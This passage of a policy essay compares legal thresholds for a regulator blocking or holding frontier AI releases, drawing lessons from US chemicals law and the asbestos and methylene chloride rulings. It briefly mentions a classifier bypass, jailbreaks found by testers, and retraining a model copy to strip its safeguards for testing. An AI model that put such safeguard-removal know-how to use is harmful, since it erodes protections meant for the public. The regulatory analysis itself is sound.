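The rule is less helpful in intermediate cases. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in February 2026 that the risk from automated research was very low, but did not agree that the company's staff survey established this. If the rule applies to the conclusion, Anthropic's decision stands, because another competent assessor agreed with it. If it applies to the reasoning, a regulator could object to the survey, but she would have to say that no competent person could have relied on it, even though Anthropic's competent staff did.

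The clear-mistake rule needs a definition of competence that doesn't simply describe what developers already do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tug companies didn't supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so an industry standard could reflect just the habits of a few hundred people who all face the same pressure to launch.

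Even a good definition won't help if the science doesn't exist. When nobody knows how to measure whether a model will behave differently after release, every developer can truthfully say that it did everything a competent assessor would have done. The repaired rule therefore covers negligence about risks that people know how to study, but allows almost any release whose dangers nobody yet knows how to assess.

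### What a demanding threshold did to chemicals law

In the United States, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set a high standard for restricting existing chemicals. Companies could continue to sell them unless the EPA found an "unreasonable risk", and the agency then had to use the "least burdensome" remedy that would protect people adequately. On paper, a clear-mistake rule would be even harder for a regulator to satisfy. Under the Act, the EPA didn't have to defer to manufacturers, and a court could uphold its findings even if the evidence also supported the opposite conclusion.

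About 62,000 chemicals were already on sale when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Stephenson's *Chemical Regulation* (2009), testimony to Congress from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals since 1976. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) gave the same number.

One reason was that the EPA often couldn't get the evidence it needed. Before it could order a company to test a chemical, it had to find that existing data were insufficient. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people or much of the environment might be exposed. Officials told the GAO that such an order could take two to ten years. By 2009 the agency had required tests for only about 200 chemicals. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical,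 but about 85 per cent of their notices contained no health or safety test data, which Stephenson attributed partly to the time and money testing takes.

#### The asbestos ban

The EPA chose asbestos as its test case because it was well known to cause cancer. The agency started work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 announced a ban on almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million for each life saved.

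Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The court said the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. It should have started with the mildest remedy, such as a warning label, and weighed the costs and benefits of each stricter option up to a ban. Because a total ban was the most burdensome remedy the law allowed, the EPA needed the strongest justification for it.

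The judges also found serious faults in the EPA's calculations. The agency had counted only the lives it would save in the first 13 years, then used lives saved after that to justify costs that otherwise looked far too high. It had not properly considered the danger from substitutes, some of which also caused cancer. For asbestos pipe, it expected to save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life.

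The asbestos pipe is a difficult case for the view that a regulator should stop only clear mistakes. Asbestos is about as clear a danger as a regulator will meet, but it was still debatable whether a company was wrong to sell the pipe.

The EPA didn't try to ban another existing chemical in the next two decades. Many people blamed the statute, and agency officials told the GAO that they probably wouldn't attempt comprehensive bans again.

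*Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023) gives a different explanation, based on the agency's internal documents. The White House budget office held up the ban after the asbestos industry lobbied it, and tried to pass the problem to the workplace safety agency. EPA officials left out risks to the general public and some known illnesses, assumed that protective equipment would reduce workers' exposure, and refused to put a money value on the lives they did count. Rothschild argues that a full calculation would have justified the ban even under the old law.

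If she is right, the five restrictions in more than thirty years are weaker evidence against demanding thresholds than they appear. A timid agency under political pressure might have achieved little under any standard. But her account doesn't resolve the problem with the testing rules, under which the EPA had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that exposure might be substantial, before it could order tests. The statute also required good analysis, which is why the agency's poor analysis mattered so much.

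#### The 2016 reform and its results

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Rothschild explains that it removed the words "least burdensome" and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, then weigh them when choosing a remedy. According to the GAO, the reform also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and required a formal EPA decision on each new chemical before a company could make it.

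To get these changes, Democrats agreed to let federal decisions override many state restrictions. States had passed more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals, some much stricter than the EPA's rules. Rothschild thinks this was a bad bargain. If the EPA wrongly found a chemical safe, states could now lose their power to restrict it. Congress faces a similar choice over the FRONTIER Act, which would give the Commerce Secretary a new power and override state laws on AI.

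The results so far are mixed. In March 2024 the EPA finally banned several uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies still used. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the lawsuits against that rule because no party had shown it was entitled to sue. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) notes that the judges left the rule in place without deciding whether it was lawful.

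The EPA was less successful with its rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule prohibited 40 uses and imposed workplace controls on 13 others, including an exposure limit of two parts per million over eight hours. The existing workplace standard allowed 25. In September 2026 the same court struck down the whole rule in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The National Law Review's *What’s Next for the Future of TSCA* (2026) says the judges held that the agency had to assess each use separately, that it couldn't assume workers went without protective equipment, and that a risk above zero isn't necessarily unreasonable. The judges also examined the studies behind the limit themselves and found the evidence too weak. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) says the court in effect refused to defer to the agency on the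 facts.

The EPA had weakened its own case in May 2025 when, after a change of president, it told the court that it would no longer defend two of its earlier legal positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). Even so, the ruling suggests that lowering a threshold doesn't help a regulator much if judges examine its science in detail.

Chemicals are a loose comparison for AI, because there are tens of thousands of them, most do their harm slowly, and a few frontier developers are much easier to supervise. Still, two features of the old law would hamper an AI regulator too. First, if she has to show a danger before she can demand a test, she will often fail, because she needs the test to show the danger. A clear-mistake rule should therefore never apply to requests for evidence. Second, if she has to estimate the cost of every milder remedy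 before stopping a release, she can't act in the five days before a launch, though that requirement would be fair before a permanent ban.

### Three alternatives

The simplest alternative is ordinary reasonableness, a standard SB 1047 would have borrowed from negligence law. The regulator asks whether a careful developer would have released the model on the same evidence. She listens to the developer's experts but can reject a view that a minority of competent people hold. This standard requires more judgement than a clear-mistake rule, so developers will find its results harder to predict.

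Another option is a sliding threshold, under which the regulator needs less evidence of danger as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to reverse. Legislators might require a 2 per cent chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, but only a 0.02 per cent chance of one that kills a million. These are roughly the break-even figures for a hold that costs $2 billion and averts 90 per cent of the harm. Legislators could divide both figures by five for cases where the developer is about to publish the weights. Because an official can always imagine a larger catastrophe, the law would also have to require evidence of how the model could cause it.

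Legislators could also let a regulator impose a short hold under a lower standard of proof, such as reasonable suspicion, and require her to meet a stricter one before extending it. The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders work roughly this way.

The table gives the likely results for the disputed release, for a developer that plans to publish the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, and for a regulator who wants to hurt the developer.

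| Test | The disputed release | Published weights | A hostile regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-mistake rule | On sale on the fifth day | Publication goes ahead unless the developer skipped an obvious test | Strong protection, if the rule covers every power she could use |
| Ordinary reasonableness | On sale with stricter classifiers until outsiders test the patch | She can block it if future misuse outweighs the benefits | Some protection, depending on the courts |
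| Sliding threshold | Depends on the size of the worst credible attack | She can block it on a small but credible risk | Weak protection unless the law fixes the figures in advance |
| Short hold, then a stricter test | A few days of testing, then usually on sale | A delay, then whatever the stricter test allows | She can do limited damage, unless she repeats the hold |

#### The disputed release

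Under a clear-mistake rule, the developer would almost certainly win, because plenty of competent people would launch once they had patched the bypass. The regulator could win only if the developer's staff had done something indefensible, such as failing to check whether the patch blocked the original prompts.

Under an ordinary reasonableness standard, the regulator could require stricter classifiers for biology because, on the earlier figures, the harm they prevent outweighs their drawbacks, but she couldn't justify a three-week hold.

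With the sliding threshold, the earlier 0.03 per cent chance of an attack is far too low to justify an override if the attack would kill 10,000 people, but just high enough if it would kill a million. The stakes do depend on the number of deaths, though it seems wrong for a release to depend so heavily on a number nobody can measure. The clear-mistake rule avoids this problem only by ignoring the size of the harm.

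A short hold is best here if several teams are ready to attack the patch immediately. If no team is ready, the stricter classifiers are better, since the developer can use them from the first day of sale.

#### Published weights

The clear-mistake rule works worst when a developer publishes a model's weights. Capable people disagree about whether developers should do this with powerful models, partly because researchers and small companies benefit greatly from published weights. As long as they disagree, a decision to publish will rarely be a clear mistake. But this is the only kind of release that nobody can withdraw, so the argument that later remedies will correct less obvious mistakes fails.

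An ordinary reasonableness standard would let the regulator weigh possible attacks in the next year against the benefits of release before the model file became public, though she might get the comparison wrong.

The sliding threshold is designed for such cases. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.5 per cent over the years that people keep copies of the model. That would justify blocking the publication of the weights, for which the threshold is 0.4 per cent. It would not justify blocking a hosted model, for which the threshold is 2 per cent, so the developer could still offer the model through its own service.

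During a short hold, testers could retrain a copy of the model to remove its remaining safeguards, then measure what information it would give a novice. Legislators would need to be careful about applying the clear-mistake rule after the hold, because the developer could then publish the weights immediately even if the testers had found alarming but inconclusive evidence. The rule is easier to accept at that stage for a hosted model, because the developer has already supplied its evidence and can still switch the model off.

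#### A hostile regulator

A clear-mistake rule is most useful for restraining an official with a grudge. Officials could hardly have called the release of Fable 5 a clear mistake when more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders thought the model was not uniquely dangerous.

But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law, and a clear-mistake rule in a new AI statute would not have bound him unless Congress had applied the rule to export law too. He could also have claimed that Anthropic's mistake was clear, leaving the company to challenge him in court. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and few courts would have decided the case sooner.

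Under an ordinary reasonableness standard, a hostile official can usually write a plausible justification. If the law gave developers a right to equal treatment, a judge could test that justification by asking why similar models were still on sale. The sliding threshold is more dangerous with a hostile official, who can pick a frightening number of deaths and then needs very little evidence.

A short hold limits the damage because it ends automatically. But even a few weeks can be expensive at launch, when a model earns the most, and an official could impose a hold at every launch by the same company. The FRONTIER Act forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but testers keep finding new jailbreaks, and each one is a new fact. Congress could close this gap by limiting the total number of days an agency may hold any one model before it has to meet the stricter test.
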